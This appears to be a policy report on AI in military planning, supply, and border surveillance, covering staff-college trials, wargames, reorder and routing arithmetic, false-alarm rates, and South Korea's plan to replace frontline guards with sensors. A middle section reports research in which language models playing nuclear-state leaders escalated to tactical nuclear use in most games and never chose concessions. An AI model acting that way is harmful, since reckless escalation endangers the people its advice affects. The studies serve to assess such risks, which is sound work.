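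The Marine Corps Command and Staff College gave a language model to a small number of students in four of its five planning exercises in 2024–25. Chapa and Cantu (2025), in *Human-Machine Planning*, used surveys and the vendor's usage records to study when students turned to it. Students used it mostly during mission analysis, early in the process, and more often when working outside their own specialty. An artillery officer was much keener to use it when assigned as a supply or information planner. In the final and largest exercise, where many students worked in their own fields, students often found that its answers repeated what they already knew, and many asked each other instead.

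This experiment can't show whether the model improved the plans, because the college didn't measure that. Students who kept using the tool in later steps reported better answers, but they may have continued because they were already good at using it. Students used the model most in fields where they were probably least able to spot an error such as the infrared weapon in cloudy weather.

*AI Command and Staff* (Wilcox and Metcalf, 2026) describes a wargame about the Pacific, held at the Army War College on 18 July 2025, in which one team used Donovan, a Scale AI system running GPT-4o. The team asked Donovan for a plan as soon as the rules allowed. The plan looked sound but did not account for limits on resources, and the team built on it for half an hour before realising that it would not work. Even then, one player defended it, saying, "The machine said it was okay." The team nearly lost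 the game because of the delay.

Wilcox and Metcalf's second example is weaker. In an exercise on 1 July, Army strategists had to propose a response to a Chinese cyberattack. Neither the students nor Donovan brought up Taiwan, which an experienced facilitator thought was an important omission. Wilcox and Metcalf conclude that language models cannot make the leap to something absent from the material in front of them. But the students missed it too, and nobody seems to have asked the model what they had overlooked. The students had not simply copied the model, since they proposed a much less aggressive policy than it had at first recommended. The evidence, which Wilcox and Metcalf themselves call anecdotal, supports the conclusion that a bad first draft can hold a team back, but it does not establish a limit on all language models.

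### Feasible plans and good plans

A plan is feasible if the force can carry it out with the time, troops and supplies it has. A good plan must also achieve the mission's purpose without losing more than the commander accepts, and still work if the enemy does something unexpected. Donovan's plan in the Pacific game was not even feasible. The DASH measure of "viable and tactically valid" sounds somewhat stricter than feasibility, but it is still a minimum standard. Lieutenant Ashley Nguyen, who took part in DASH 3, described some of the AI's outputs as "about 80% solutions" that gave her a starting point.

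A pass rate is also an average over all the plans, while the commander will carry out only one. If people produce three plans, each with an independent 48% chance of being valid, there is an 86% chance that at least one is valid. That is enough if somebody can recognise a valid one. Software could also have a 97% pass rate and never produce the plan that an excellent officer would have thought of. A fairer test would compare the plan a commander chooses when she uses the software with the plan she chooses without it.

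The difference between a feasible plan and a good one is much larger when the enemy adapts. In the following invented example, a planner must send supplies by a northern or a southern road, and the enemy has enough troops to ambush only one. The table gives the tonnes that arrive.

| Road used | Ambush on northern road | Ambush on southern road |
|---|---|---|
| North | 40 | 100 |
| South | 90 | 50 |

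If supplies can travel by either a northern or a southern road, and past ambushes were all in the south, software that learns from records of those ambushes will recommend the northern road, and 100 tonnes will arrive. The same will happen in any test where the enemy stays in the south. A real enemy who notices the pattern will move north, and then only 40 tonnes will arrive.

The planner can protect herself by being unpredictable. If she uses the northern road with probability *p*, the average delivery is 90 − 50*p* tonnes when the ambush is in the north and 50 + 50*p* tonnes when it is in the south. These are equal when *p* is 0.4, so if she chooses the northern road at random 40% of the time, she delivers 70 tonnes on average wherever the enemy waits. A fixed choice of road guarantees at most 50 tonnes. A ranking that always puts the same road first therefore cannot match the random choice,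 however accurate its figures are.

Software could be good at this kind of problem. Ohlund argues in Henley's article that generating many routes and combinations of supporting units keeps options open as a situation develops, and a commander with more workable options is harder to predict. But the published accounts of DASH do not describe an enemy who studied the software's plans for patterns and changed tactics to exploit them, and the enemy in the COA-GPT experiment did not adapt.

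The trials also did little to test planning with missing data. The DASH 3 documents included the probability that each missile or jammer would defeat a given target. In a war, some of those probabilities will be wrong without anyone knowing which, since the enemy may have modified its radar last week. David Ware of the consulting firm McKinsey told Air & Space Forces Magazine that a targeting model trained on historical information will be biased towards it. In the same article, Major General Michele Edmondson, who oversees the Air Force's communications and cyber systems, said the service struggles with data integrity.

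Wilcox and Metcalf expect AI to fail badly and unpredictably in new situations and think human command copes better. They may be right, but people in DASH 3 did poorly on unfamiliar problems, so human performance needs testing too. Evaluators could delete a fifth of the data, make another fifth out of date, and give the same package to people and software. The number of valid plans would matter less than whether the people or the software detected the problem and requested better information.

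### How language models choose in a simulated crisis

A planning tool might produce only feasible plans and still favour a certain kind, such as the more aggressive ones. Payne (2026), in *AI Arms and Influence*, studied this by having three language models play the leaders of rival nuclear-armed states. The study is useful because it records what models choose over many moves when an opponent is also choosing, although, as Payne says, nobody is proposing that language models make nuclear decisions.

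Three models, GPT-5.2, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 3 Flash, played 21 games with 329 turns in total. On each turn, a model assessed the situation, predicted its opponent's next move, announced an intention and then chose an action, which did not have to match the announcement. Both sides moved at the same time, choosing from 30 options described in words that ranged from complete surrender to all-out nuclear war.

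The models used at least one tactical nuclear weapon in 95% of the games. No model ever chose any of the eight options that involved a concession, even when it was losing. GPT-5.2 lost all four of its games without a deadline and won six of the eight with one. The median of its highest escalation level in each game was 175 without a deadline and 900 with one, on a scale where 450 marked tactical nuclear use and 1,000 all-out nuclear war. Payne concedes that the deadlines belonged to particular scenarios, so he can't fully separate their effect from that of the scenarios' other features. Still, headquarters plan under deadlines, and a model that seems cautious in a test without a deadline may not stay cautious when it has one.

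The 95% figure is the share of games that included tactical nuclear use, so it is a poor guide to how often a model would recommend such an attack when asked once. An average game had almost 16 turns, or about 31 choices by the two sides together. If each choice carried an independent 10% chance of tactical nuclear use, 96% of games would include it at least once.

A post on the forum LessWrong, *Strategic nuclear war twice as likely to occur by accident*, criticises the random accidents that Payne built into the game. Nuclear-level actions had a 5–15% chance of becoming one to three steps more severe, and accidents never made an action milder. They happened 46 times and caused two of the three all-out nuclear wars. Payne reports that those two outcomes were accidental, but he also writes that GPT had "proved willing" to go that far, which his own data do not support. The accidents can't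 explain the absence of concessions, however, because they affected only actions already at the nuclear level. The post's other complaint, that aggression went together with winning, may be more relevant to that absence, because players in a game with a winner have little reason to settle.

Panda and Reddie (2026) argue more broadly, in *I'm Sorry, Dave. I'm Afraid I Can't De-escalate*, that wargames exist to study human judgement, so games between language models reveal something about the models but very little about how people would behave in a crisis. They also find the escalation unsurprising, because the public literature on nuclear strategy contains much more about threats and resolve than about backing down. Both points seem right, but the first does not count against the study for a headquarters considering a language model as an adviser, because the headquarters wants to know about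 the model. If the second explains the results, a planning model trained on similar texts could have the same bias towards escalation.

Models chose nuclear weapons less often in a later and much larger test. *The Nuclear Decision-Making Benchmark* (Jensen, Reynolds and colleagues, 2026) collected about 380,000 answers from eight models to 151 scenarios. The team came from CSIS and Scale AI, which sells planning software to the Pentagon. Every model recommended using nuclear weapons in fewer than 2% of its answers to the escalation scenarios, although threats were much more common. The models answered single multiple-choice questions with no opponent to respond, which may account for much of the difference from Payne's results. The study had no human comparison group, so it doesn't show whether experts would have answered more cautiously.

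For ordinary planning, how often the answers changed is the more useful result. Jensen and colleagues asked every question five times, with the options in random order, and a model gave the same answer all five times on only 43% of the escalation questions. The figure ranged from 25% for DeepSeek's model to 72% for Google's. On 24% of the questions, a model chose a nuclear option in some runs and a non-nuclear one in others. Planners could easily ask a question five times to find such disagreement, but this would not tell them which answer was right.

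Jensen and colleagues also repeated a small sample of the questions with "None of the above" as an added option. The models chose it in 40 of 136 answers. In arms control, where the original choices were only to cooperate or not, they rejected both in 14 of 24 answers and each time proposed cooperating on certain conditions.

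## How does AI help to keep forces supplied?

Supply planning software has been in real use for much longer than the tools in the trials above. In autumn 1990, as American forces gathered in Saudi Arabia for the Gulf War, developers built the Dynamic Analysis and Replanning Tool (DART) for US Transportation Command. A large deployment depends on a database of what has to move, where it is going and when it must arrive. Berliner, Thacker and McCormack (1992), in *Dynamic Analysis and Replanning Tool (DART) Final Functional Description*, write that creating or changing such a database often took longer than the crisis itself. Planners could also wait days between running a transport simulation and acting on the result. DART let them edit the database, run the simulation and see the workload at each port from their own desks, which cut the wait to minutes.

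Berliner worked for BBN, one of the companies that built DART, and the figure covers only the time an analysis took, not whether tanks arrived sooner. Much of the improvement came from ordinary computing, since Berliner and colleagues list faster workstations, a modern database and a graphical interface among the main benefits. BBN's *The Common Prototyping Environment* (1997) confirms that planners used an early version of DART during the war.

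DART's documented benefit is faster analysis, but the program is best known for a much larger claim. *Smart Planning* (Tate, 1996) cites a US Department of Commerce report that DART alone repaid everything the government had spent on AI research over 30 years. Checking that claim would require an estimate of what the deployment would have cost without DART, which Tate doesn't give.

### Transportation Command in the war with Iran

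The United States began its campaign against Iran on 28 February 2026. Iran held up shipping near the Strait of Hormuz and attacked American bases with drones and missiles. Transportation Command rerouted aircraft and cargo through other ports and airfields, and spread its fuel over more storage sites. General Randall Reed, who heads the command, said information technology and some "smart" systems had helped it follow events and develop options faster, according to DefenseScoop's *Transcom turns to AI-enabled logistics, data-driven planning as Middle East disruptions intensify*. He didn't name the systems or say which route changes they had suggested. He also said the command never plans around a single route to success, so its staff might have found the same alternatives without AI.

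Reed was a little more specific in DefenseScoop's *Combatant commands generating war plans ‘faster and sooner’ with AI*, saying that AI helps predict when weather and sea conditions will speed up a flow of cargo, slow it down or force a change of route. The command can easily check such predictions against ships' actual arrival dates, but neither article includes such a comparison.

Cameron Stanley, the Pentagon's chief digital and AI officer, gave Congress more figures that May, but hardly any concerned supply. Stanley (2026) claims that the time needed to coordinate targeting in the Middle East fell from weeks to hours, and that Maven Smart System, the map-based data platform, has over 50,000 users. On logistics, he reports that his office set up two-way sharing of datasets such as GATES, which tracks air cargo and passengers, and TRAC2ES, which tracks patients. Shared data may well have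 helped, but neither Reed nor Stanley gives a measured result, such as the share of deliveries that arrived on time, or the number of units that ran out of fuel, with and without the software.

Defense One's *Maven is becoming the Pentagon's everything app* reports that Stanley told a conference the department is adding data on readiness, supply chains and budgets to Maven. He said the war had also shown that the department needs a better way to plan operations against a 90-day view of munitions stocks. Apparently the military could strike thousands of targets quickly but had trouble working out how many munitions those strikes would leave for the next three months.

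### From a forecast to an ammunition order

Mikolic-Torreira and Probasco propose a system for supplying artillery units through Maven, which would include the constantly updated ammunition order from the first section. The system does not exist, although some of its parts may be in development. The table shows what the software would take over at each step and where they mention a person's decision or review.

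| Step | How it works today | What the software would do | Human role |
|---|---|---|---|
| Forecast demand | Planners use the pace of operations, planned targets and the enemy situation | Use the targets already in Maven | None specified |
| Collect stock reports | Units report stock, use and needs for the next 24 to 72 hours | Update the figures in near-real time from digital reports | None specified |
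| Draft the order | Staff check the reports, find stocks and write the order by hand | Keep a draft order continuously up to date | A commander reviews the draft and decides when to send it |
| Plan delivery | Staff coordinate trucks, routes, supply points and receiving units | Produce a delivery plan in minutes | Soldiers review and refine the plan |

The commander decides at the third step, but the quantities in the order depend on the first two. If the forecast is 3,000 rounds too low, the order's arithmetic will still be correct, so she has little reason to refuse it. As a safeguard, an operations officer could approve the forecast separately, since he is more likely than a supply clerk to know that tomorrow's attack is now planned to be larger.

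A commander may also approve an order she has never read if the draft changes by the minute. She might read one version at 14:00 and send a different one at 14:10, because the system moved 200 rounds from one battery to another after new stock reports arrived. Developers could prevent this fairly easily by freezing the version under review and marking any later changes.

### When to reorder

Software that manages stocks needs a rule for when to order more. A standard one is:

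reorder point = d × L + z × s × √L

The average daily use is *d*, and the lead time *L* is the number of days between ordering and delivery. The standard deviation *s* measures how much use varies from day to day. The first part of the formula covers expected use while the unit waits for delivery. The second part is a safety margin that grows with *z*, a number someone chooses based on how much risk of running out is acceptable.

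Suppose a battery fires 400 rounds a day on average, with a standard deviation of 120, and resupply takes three days. With *z* at 1.645, the reorder point is 400 × 3 + 1.645 × 120 × √3, or about 1,542 rounds. If daily use follows a bell curve and each day's use is independent of the others, ordering at that point gives the battery a 95% chance of having enough rounds until the delivery.

That leaves a 5% chance of running out during each wait. If ten batteries follow the same rule and their use varies independently, there is a 40% chance that at least one runs out. Raising *z* to 2.326 cuts the risk for each battery to 1% but requires about 140 more rounds per battery. Supplying those rounds takes up stock and truck capacity, so choosing *z* is a command decision, even though it may look like a technical setting.

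The rule fails badly when the fighting changes. If use doubles to 800 rounds a day just after the battery reorders, its 1,542 rounds last only 1.9 days, and it has nothing to fire for about a day until the trucks arrive. Under the rule's conditions this would almost never happen, because 2,400 rounds in three days is nearly six standard deviations above the average. But a battery usually fires more for a reason, such as an enemy offensive, that is likely to last for several days.

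Updating *d* works better than raising *z*, which would have to be almost 5.8 to cover the doubling and would make the battery carry the extra shells on quiet days too. If planners know that an attack tomorrow will take 800 rounds a day, the same formula gives a reorder point of about 2,742, and the battery can order in time. This is the strongest argument for Mikolic-Torreira and Probasco's first step, since Maven already contains the planned targets and an ordinary stock system has only past consumption data. That step helps much less with a surprise enemy attack, which won't be in any target list, so an officer who expects one needs to be able to raise the forecast by hand.

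Lead times vary as well. If deliveries take three days on average with a standard deviation of one day, the safety margin rises from about 342 rounds to about 742. (The term s × √L becomes √(L × s² + d² × 1²).) In this example, a more reliable road would reduce the safety margin more than a perfect forecast of daily use would.

### Planning the deliveries

Once ammunition has been ordered, a delivery plan must specify which vehicle carries each load, the order of its stops and the route it takes. Mathematicians call this a vehicle routing problem. The vehicles may be trucks, aircraft or the ground robots that carry supplies to some Ukrainian positions.

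Besides truck capacities and closed roads, the constraints often include a time window for each delivery. For example, an artillery battery that moves at 04:00 may be able to unload shells only between 01:00 and 03:30. Finding the best possible plan is often impractical for a large problem, so routing software typically starts with a reasonable plan and improves it. It might move one stop from a full truck to a half-empty truck passing nearby, check that every delivery still falls inside its time window, and keep the change if total driving time falls.

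Threatened roads make it harder to say what counts as an improvement. Suppose a truck can take a short road in two hours with a 10% chance of being destroyed, or a long road in five hours with a 1% chance. Software that minimises driving time will choose the short road. To make it consider the danger, somebody has to express the loss of a truck, its cargo and its crew as a number of hours, *P*:

- Short road: 2 + 0.10*P*
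- Long road: 5 + 0.01*P*

The two routes rank equally when *P* is about 33. The software sends the truck down the short road if the planner enters 30 hours and the long way round if she enters 40. Many officers would dislike putting such a value on a crew, but leaving danger out of the calculation has the same effect as entering zero.

A delivery deadline can override *P*, the penalty the software gives to danger. If an artillery battery must have its shells within four hours and the longer, safer road takes more time than that, the software rejects that road however high *P* is. The deadline may come from a day-old stock forecast, so a mistake in another part of the system can send a crew down the dangerous road. A planner who could see that the deadline had ruled out the safer road might phone the battery and ask whether six hours would be soon enough.

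Parcel companies already rely on such software, but Mikolic-Torreira and Probasco acknowledge that UPS doesn't deliver off-road or in contested areas. They point to Army research on mapping usable routes. Those maps should help convoys avoid mud and weak bridges, but an enemy who learns the convoys' habits poses a different problem, as in the earlier example of the northern and southern roads.

### Air tasking as the same problem

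Mikolic-Torreira and Probasco argue that planning a day's air missions is mathematically the same kind of problem as delivering ammunition. Bases correspond to warehouses, weapons to parcels, aircraft to vans and targets to addresses.

The comparison with parcel delivery applies to only part of the 72-hour cycle. Senior commanders give guidance in the first 12 hours. Staff then develop and rank targets, match weapons to them, allocate aircraft and write the detailed orders, which go out 12 hours before the missions begin. Mikolic-Torreira and Probasco think software is unlikely to match weapons to targets reliably, and would leave that to experienced people. (DASH 2 tested this task, and some of the software's answers ignored the weather.) They see a close resemblance to parcel delivery in the allocation of aircraft, which they estimate might take a few hours, including review, instead of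 the present 12 to 18.

That estimate is plausible, but the figure for the present process comes from a 2005 dissertation, and nobody has tested the proposed system because it doesn't exist. Even if software instantly completed every stage between the guidance and the issue of the orders, the cycle would still take 24 hours unless commanders gave guidance in less than 12 hours or squadrons needed less than 12 hours' notice.

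Being able to change a plan late may be worth more than planning faster. Staff lock the target list 36 hours before the missions. Except in the simplest cases, people don't have time to work out how a later addition would affect all the other missions. Software could do this and show a commander several ways to fit in the new mission. She would also need to see which missions each option cancels.

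### Predicting breakdowns

Supply staff also have to provide spare parts. Predictive maintenance uses records and sensor readings, such as temperature and vibration, to estimate which parts are likely to fail, so that mechanics can order spares in time and replace the parts before they break. The alternatives are to wait for a breakdown or to replace parts on a fixed schedule, which wastes some that would have lasted longer.

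The usefulness of the predictions depends heavily on how rare the failures are. Suppose 20 of an army's 1,000 trucks will have a gearbox failure next month. A model detects 16 of them and wrongly flags 5% of the 980 healthy trucks. Mechanics receive 65 warnings, of which 49 are false alarms. If an inspection takes two hours, they spend 130 hours to prevent 16 breakdowns, which is probably worthwhile if those trucks would otherwise have stopped on a threatened road. If mechanics can only check a gearbox by replacing it, they will replace 49 good ones, which may cause a shortage of spares.

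It is hard to verify that maintenance software prevents breakdowns. Once a mechanic has replaced a gearbox, nobody can observe whether the old one would have failed, so a vendor could count all 65 replacements as prevented breakdowns. An auditor could examine the removed parts for damage or compare breakdowns in similar units with and without the software. The number of warnings and the number of connected trucks are poor measures of success. Peacetime results also might not hold in war, when crews drive further on worse roads and postpone repairs.

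### Late and missing data

In 1992, DART's developers expected that easier access to transport data might create a need for more accurate data. Mikolic-Torreira and Probasco still consider access to data the main obstacle, ahead of writing the software. Units' stock reports have a reputation for being incomplete and inaccurate. Other information is in spreadsheets, slides, notebooks or somebody's head. A Pentagon review identified much the same problem 20 years ago. Since then, the armed forces have become much better at sharing intelligence and the positions of their own units, but have made relatively little progress in sharing data on ammunition stocks, drivers and spare parts.

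Late reports can greatly increase the risk of running out of ammunition. Suppose the reports from the battery that reorders at 1,542 rounds always arrive a day late. When the software registers 1,542, the battery has already fired about another 400, and the remaining rounds have to last three days. The 1,542 rounds must therefore cover four days of use instead of three, which raises the chance of running out from 5% to about 60%. The software has followed its rule exactly, so the commander who approved the order would find no error in it. If the system displayed the age of each report, she would at least know to check for delays.

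Missing data can make an impossible plan look feasible. Mikolic-Torreira and Probasco give the example of a mission that needs two aircraft to carry a particular missile. The software finds two suitable F-35s and two available pilots, but without data on the pilots' qualifications it can't establish whether they may use that missile, so someone has to ring the squadron. A carefully designed system would mark the pilots as "unknown" and prompt that call rather than count them as qualified.

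Units have some good reasons to guard their data. They worry that others will misread the figures, overlook their limitations or, in some cases, find mistakes. In January 2026 Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth ordered the services to maintain catalogues of their data and give others access to it. Such an order can get units to share their data, but it doesn't correct errors in the data, such as a wrong ammunition count. Mikolic-Torreira and Probasco suggest involving the people who own the data in deciding how the software uses it, which seems more likely to improve accuracy.

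### Who goes short

Even with perfect data and routing, some units would not get everything they need. Reed (2026) told senators that every regional commander needs more from the tanker fleet, and that when ships can't carry enough, aircraft have to carry the load. He also expects forces in contested areas to use more fuel and ammunition. When supplies run short, a priority list determines which units get less than they need.

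In this invented example, a brigade has 1,000 rounds. An attack in the north needs 600, an attack in the south needs 500, and a battalion defending a bridge needs 300. None of these operations can go ahead safely without its full amount.

| Rule | North gets | South gets | Bridge gets | What remains possible |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Same percentage for each | 429 | 357 | 214 | None of the three |
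| North, then south, then bridge | 600 | 400 | 0 | Northern attack |
| North, then bridge, then south | 600 | 100 | 300 | Northern attack and defence |
| South, then bridge, then north | 200 | 500 | 300 | Southern attack and defence |

Sharing the rounds in proportion to need leaves every operation short, even though it looks fair. If a dashboard showed only the percentage of requested rounds delivered, every row would show 71%, and a commander could not tell a workable allocation from a useless one.

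Suppose the software applies the third rule and the trucks leave at 18:00. The commander may still expect to choose between the two attacks at midnight, but the southern one now has only 100 of the 500 rounds it needs. Whoever set the priorities has effectively chosen between the attacks. If she set them herself that afternoon, knowing their effect, she made that choice herself. But if they were left over from last week's operation, approving a routine ammunition order has committed her to a plan she had not chosen. The order should therefore show her which units will be short of ammunition and which plans will no longer be possible.

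The rule also affects what units report. Under proportional sharing, the southern battalion could ask for 800 rounds instead of 500 and receive 471 instead of 357, leaving less for the other two battalions. An experienced supply officer may know which battalion exaggerates and adjust for it, but software will do so only if someone has built in a check.

The Pentagon is already helping to develop software for such decisions. Stanley says his office is providing money and expertise for Indo-Pacific Command's Joint Sustainment Decision Tool, which he describes as a "decision layer for sustainment and risk". He does not explain in his testimony who sets the tool's priorities, or whether commanders can see which other options a supply decision rules out.

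## Can sensors and software replace sentries?

A guard usually has less time to decide than a commander reviewing an ammunition order. Software can help by watching hundreds of cameras at once without tiring, which no sentry can do. But cameras can't stop an intruder, so the number of soldiers a base or border needs also depends on how quickly someone has to reach the intruder.

### From sensor to response

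Guarding a fence with sensors involves six steps.

| Step | What happens | What software can do | What still needs people |
|---|---|---|---|
| Detect | A sensor registers movement, heat or a cut wire | Watch every feed day and night | Repairing sensors and clearing plants from the view |
| Track | The system follows the object | Pass it from one camera to the next | Covering blind spots |
| Classify | The system sorts it as a person, animal or vehicle | Sort most clear images almost instantly | Telling the system about friendly patrols and flights |
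| Alert | A guard receives a warning | Show the right video and put urgent warnings first | Very little |
| Verify | Someone decides whether the warning is real | Turn a camera or launch a drone | A guard to judge the picture, or go and look |
| Send people | Soldiers find and stop the intruder | Suggest a team and a route | Soldiers close enough to arrive in time |

Software saves the most time in the first four steps. Verification also gets faster when the picture is clear, and the guard can then do it from many kilometres away. In thick fog, someone may have to walk to the fence to check. Weapons that must fire within seconds may leave no time for verification.

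Software does little for the last step, because soldiers still have to cover the ground. An intruder who gets through a fence and walks on at 4 kilometres an hour could be up to 670 metres away after ten minutes, which leaves about 0.7 square kilometres to search on that side of the fence. After an hour, the area is about 25 square kilometres. If the nearest patrol is 40 minutes away, classifying him five seconds sooner barely reduces the area it has to search.

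Alarms and the troops meant to respond to them can fail in the same incident. In March 2020, two civilians cut through the fence of South Korea's naval base on Jeju island. Choi, in *Jeju Naval Base Fence Cut Alarm Malfunction*, reports that no alarm sounded because the function that detects moving objects was not working. The base's squad on five-minute standby arrived two hours after the intrusion.

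Classification can fail even when the sensors work well. In August 2026 South Korean troops used radar and thermal cameras to detect an American reconnaissance drone, but treated it as unidentified because they did not know its flight plan. Better image recognition would not have helped much. Days later the same corps nearly shot down a South Korean test drone, according to an opposition lawmaker quoted in Herald Business' *Cracks in military's reporting, readiness and weapons management*.

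### Why most alarms are false

As with the gearbox warnings, most alarms at a fence are false because real intrusions are rare. In an invented example, one million movements occur near a border fence each year, and 50 of them are intrusions. The software detects 98% of the intrusions and wrongly flags 0.5% of the harmless movements, such as deer and swaying branches. It therefore raises 0.98 × 50 = 49 real alarms and 0.005 × 999,950, or about 5,000, false ones. Only about one alarm in 100 is real, even though the software correctly ignores 99.5% of the harmless movements.

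| Intrusions detected | Harmless movements flagged | Real alarms | False alarms | Share of alarms that are real |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 98% | 0.5% | 49 | About 5,000 | About 1 in 100 |
| 98% | 0.05% | 49 | About 500 | About 1 in 11 |
| 90% | 0.05% | 45 | About 500 | About 1 in 12 |

Detecting every intrusion instead of 98% of them would add only one real alarm a year, so the figure in the first row would still be about one in 100. Buyers who ask only for the detection rate therefore learn very little about what the guards will experience.

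With about 5,000 false alarms a year, a guard who is on duty a third of the time would see a real alarm roughly every three weeks, after about 100 false ones, and many people would stop hurrying. If two soldiers spent an hour checking each alarm, they would use about 10,000 soldier-hours a year, more than the 8,760 needed to keep one sentry on duty day and night. Checking by camera avoids most of that work, provided the guards still look carefully.

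Developers can usually reduce false alarms by making the software flag only clearer cases, but it then misses more intruders. The software in the third row misses five a year instead of one, but it may still protect the border better. If guards respond to every one of its alarms, they will stop 45 intruders, compared with about 25 if they respond to only half of the alarms in the first row.

### South Korea's plan

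South Korea wants to rely much more on such systems along its border with North Korea. In April 2026 Ahn Gyu-back, then defence minister, announced that he would cut the number of soldiers at frontline guard posts from about 22,000 to about 6,000, as Yun reported in the Dong-A Ilbo newspaper. These posts, called general outposts (GOPs), are on the southern side of the Demilitarized Zone, the strip of land between the two countries.

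The announcement raised concerns about gaps in surveillance. According to the newspaper ABC Color, Ahn responded on Facebook that 6,000 was a target for around 2040 and that the military would move toward it in stages, after checking whether each stage was workable.

South Korea is turning to automated guarding mainly because, like Japan, which is doing the same at its bases, it is running short of young people. *Defense minister pushes military overhaul to address troop shortage* (Korea Times, 2026) reports that the number of conscripts could fall from 220,000 in 2025 to around 160,000 in the coming years. Ahn called the old system of lining the fence with troops "physically impossible" to maintain (Stars and Stripes, 2026).

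The shortage explains only part of the cut. Conscript numbers would fall by 27%, and cutting the guard-post force by the same percentage would leave 16,000 soldiers there. The ministry would withdraw another 10,000 because it wants to switch to what Ahn described as "area defence", in which AI-based surveillance covers the front and most of the soldiers wait at bases further back until an emergency.

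The border is about 250 kilometres long. If 6,000 soldiers worked in three shifts, at most 2,000 would be on duty at once, or about eight per kilometre, compared with about 29 today. The real figures would be lower, since some soldiers are on leave and others cook or command. Eight soldiers per kilometre may be plenty for watching screens, but it is less clear that they could also verify alarms on foot, search for an intruder and keep watching the rest of the fence.

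The Army gave parliament a more detailed plan on 19 October 2026. Brigades in the frontline divisions now take turns guarding the fence. Hwang (2026), in *Army plans new GOP security units as border surveillance shifts toward AI*, reports that dedicated guard units will take over in the 5th and 22nd divisions on 1 October 2027 as a trial. If it goes well, the Army will create larger guard brigades, one for each corps. The combat units behind the fence can then concentrate on training.

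Dedicated guards might get better at telling a deer from a person, or might get used to ignoring alarms. The Army could easily find out by staging intrusions in the trial's first month and again a year later.

VOA's *한국 육군, GOP 경비여단 창설 계획. 최전방 경계작전 일원화 위해* reports that the South Korean Army wants to finish upgrading its existing surveillance system by 2028, convert coastal surveillance to AI by 2031 and complete an AI control system for border operations by 2033. It also plans to add walking robots, reconnaissance and attack drones, defences against enemy drones and remotely controlled weapons. Each forward brigade behind the fence will gain a new infantry battalion, so part of the plan moves soldiers away from the fence but still relies on them.

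The border system now due in 2033 may already be behind schedule. In October 2025 the Army was aiming to have an AI control platform for the border by 2030, according to 신, in *육·해·공군, 국감 제시한 미래상 AI & 유무인복합*. If this is the same system, it fell three years behind in one year, though the Army may have been describing two different systems. In January 2024 the procurement agency promised a more limited system, AI cameras for the eastern part of the border, by that December, according to KBS World's *Seúl refuerza frontera intercoreana mediante IA*. The cameras were meant to distinguish people from animals and reduce false alarms.

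Critics doubt that technology can replace so many soldiers, especially while North Korea is strengthening its positions and its troops are crossing the line more often. Asia Economy reports that the defence ministry also has far too few of the processors AI needs and no centre to house more. More funding can probably solve both of these problems by 2033.

Jamming and cyberattacks are a more serious concern. *GOP 철책 대신 AI·로봇"… 육군, 유·무인 복합전투체계 전면 전환* (오) describes trials at the 5th Division in which robots patrol near the fence while soldiers control them from further back. The article warns that such systems will depend on how well the Army copes with disrupted communications. An enemy is most likely to jam the links during an attack, when the soldiers at the rear need to know where to go.

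### Earlier sensors on the same border

In 2012, South Korea's military began building a "scientific" surveillance system of cameras and fence sensors, which the ministry promoted as able to defend the front with fewer troops. Yang's *Forward Area Modernization System Still Defective* reports that every competing company failed the tests and that the military then relaxed the requirements because commanders at the time saw installing the system as an achievement. The system had 2,749 faults and errors between September 2015 and August 2020, about 1.5 a day.

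One of the requirements the military relaxed was the fence sensors' detection rate. 신 reports in *대북경계 근본적 한계?* that it first demanded 99%, then accepted 90% when the sensors achieved no more. With 50 intrusions a year, this raises the expected number of misses from about one every two years to five a year.

The same article cites an Army analysis from May 2020 that found an alarm every four and a half minutes on average, and 19 call-outs a month in a typical division. If the alarm rate is for a whole division, about 9,600 alarms a month led to 19 call-outs, or about one for every 500 alarms. If it is for a single control room, the share was even smaller. A call-out does not mean there was an intruder, so the share of real alarms was probably lower still.

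In February 2021 a North Korean man swam ashore on South Korea's east coast. The military's surveillance equipment detected him ten times, but the military missed eight of those detections. Lee Chae-ik, an opposition lawmaker who had obtained the Joint Chiefs of Staff's figures, said the guards had come to assume that alarms were malfunctions and so did not follow them up properly. His explanation fits the alarm rate well, although tired guards or poor night images could also explain some of the misses. Many of the cameras were past their service life by then, and suppliers had stopped making 7 of the 12 types.

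Yang reports in *GOP and Coastal Border Security Systems Were Both Inadequate* that the system also failed to raise an alarm when a defector crossed the fence in November 2020. The article also cites another opposition lawmaker, who said military investigators had found that a Chinese company hid code for stealing secrets in cameras meant for the coast. A flaw in a camera model can affect every post that uses it, whereas a sentry who falls asleep affects only one.

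Much of this record concerns cameras from 2012 and 2013, and current software is far better at recognising people in images. It might have caught the swimmer, but a more recent case would have been harder. On 24 October 2026 a woman in her thirties entered the restricted area south of the fence in Cheorwon county, and the next day she reached the fence and cut its sensor cable. In OhmyNews' *성일종, '신병 확보 전 수색 종료' 비판... 군 지휘부 문책 요구*, Seong Il-jong, also an opposition lawmaker, says soldiers had spotted her on the first day, assumed she was picking wild greens and called off the search without finding her. When the cable alarm sounded at 10:55 the next morning, they saw nobody on the video and blamed an animal. They saw her on camera at about noon and then sent troops to detain her.

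The sensor in the cable worked, and no image classifier can recognise a person outside the picture. The guards' guess might have been sensible on an ordinary morning, when perhaps one alarm in 100 is real, but an unidentified person had been in the area the day before. If that makes a real alarm 100 times as likely, the odds go from 1:99 to roughly even, and the guards should send someone to look. Software could make this adjustment automatically, but only if somebody enters the earlier sighting, which Seong says the soldiers never reported to their superiors.

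Seong wants the commanders punished, so his account may leave out points in their favour. The chairman of the Joint Chiefs conceded that the initial attempt to detain her had gone wrong. A spokesman also pointed out that the outer line is meant to protect civilians from mines and other dangers and depends on their cooperation, while the fence is meant to guard against the enemy. This fairly answers criticism that she got into the area, but it doesn't explain the hour after the alarm.

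A month later, soldiers in the same county detained another woman about 200 metres south of the fence before she could reach it, according to Segye Ilbo's *철원 GOP 철책 접근한 30대 여성 붙잡혀… 탈북민으로 파악*. She was carrying snacks and alcohol but no tools for cutting wire.

### The Gaza fence on 7 October 2023

Israel's barrier around Gaza is the main case against relying on sensors, because Hamas, the Palestinian armed group, broke through it on a huge scale. The barrier cost $1.1 billion, ran above and below ground along the 40-mile border, and was meant mainly to stop attacks through tunnels. The Christian Science Monitor's *How Israel failed to anticipate Hamas* lists radar, cameras, other sensors and remotely operated weapons among the barrier's equipment. The weapons let soldiers fire at someone near the fence without being there.

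DW reports that Hamas used cheap drones against this equipment and that its fighters also knocked out surveillance cameras. A remotely operated gun needs a camera to aim and a working link to its operator. If either fails, the gun is useless, even if the gun itself is undamaged. A sentry with a rifle doesn't need a camera or a link, but attackers can kill a sentry.

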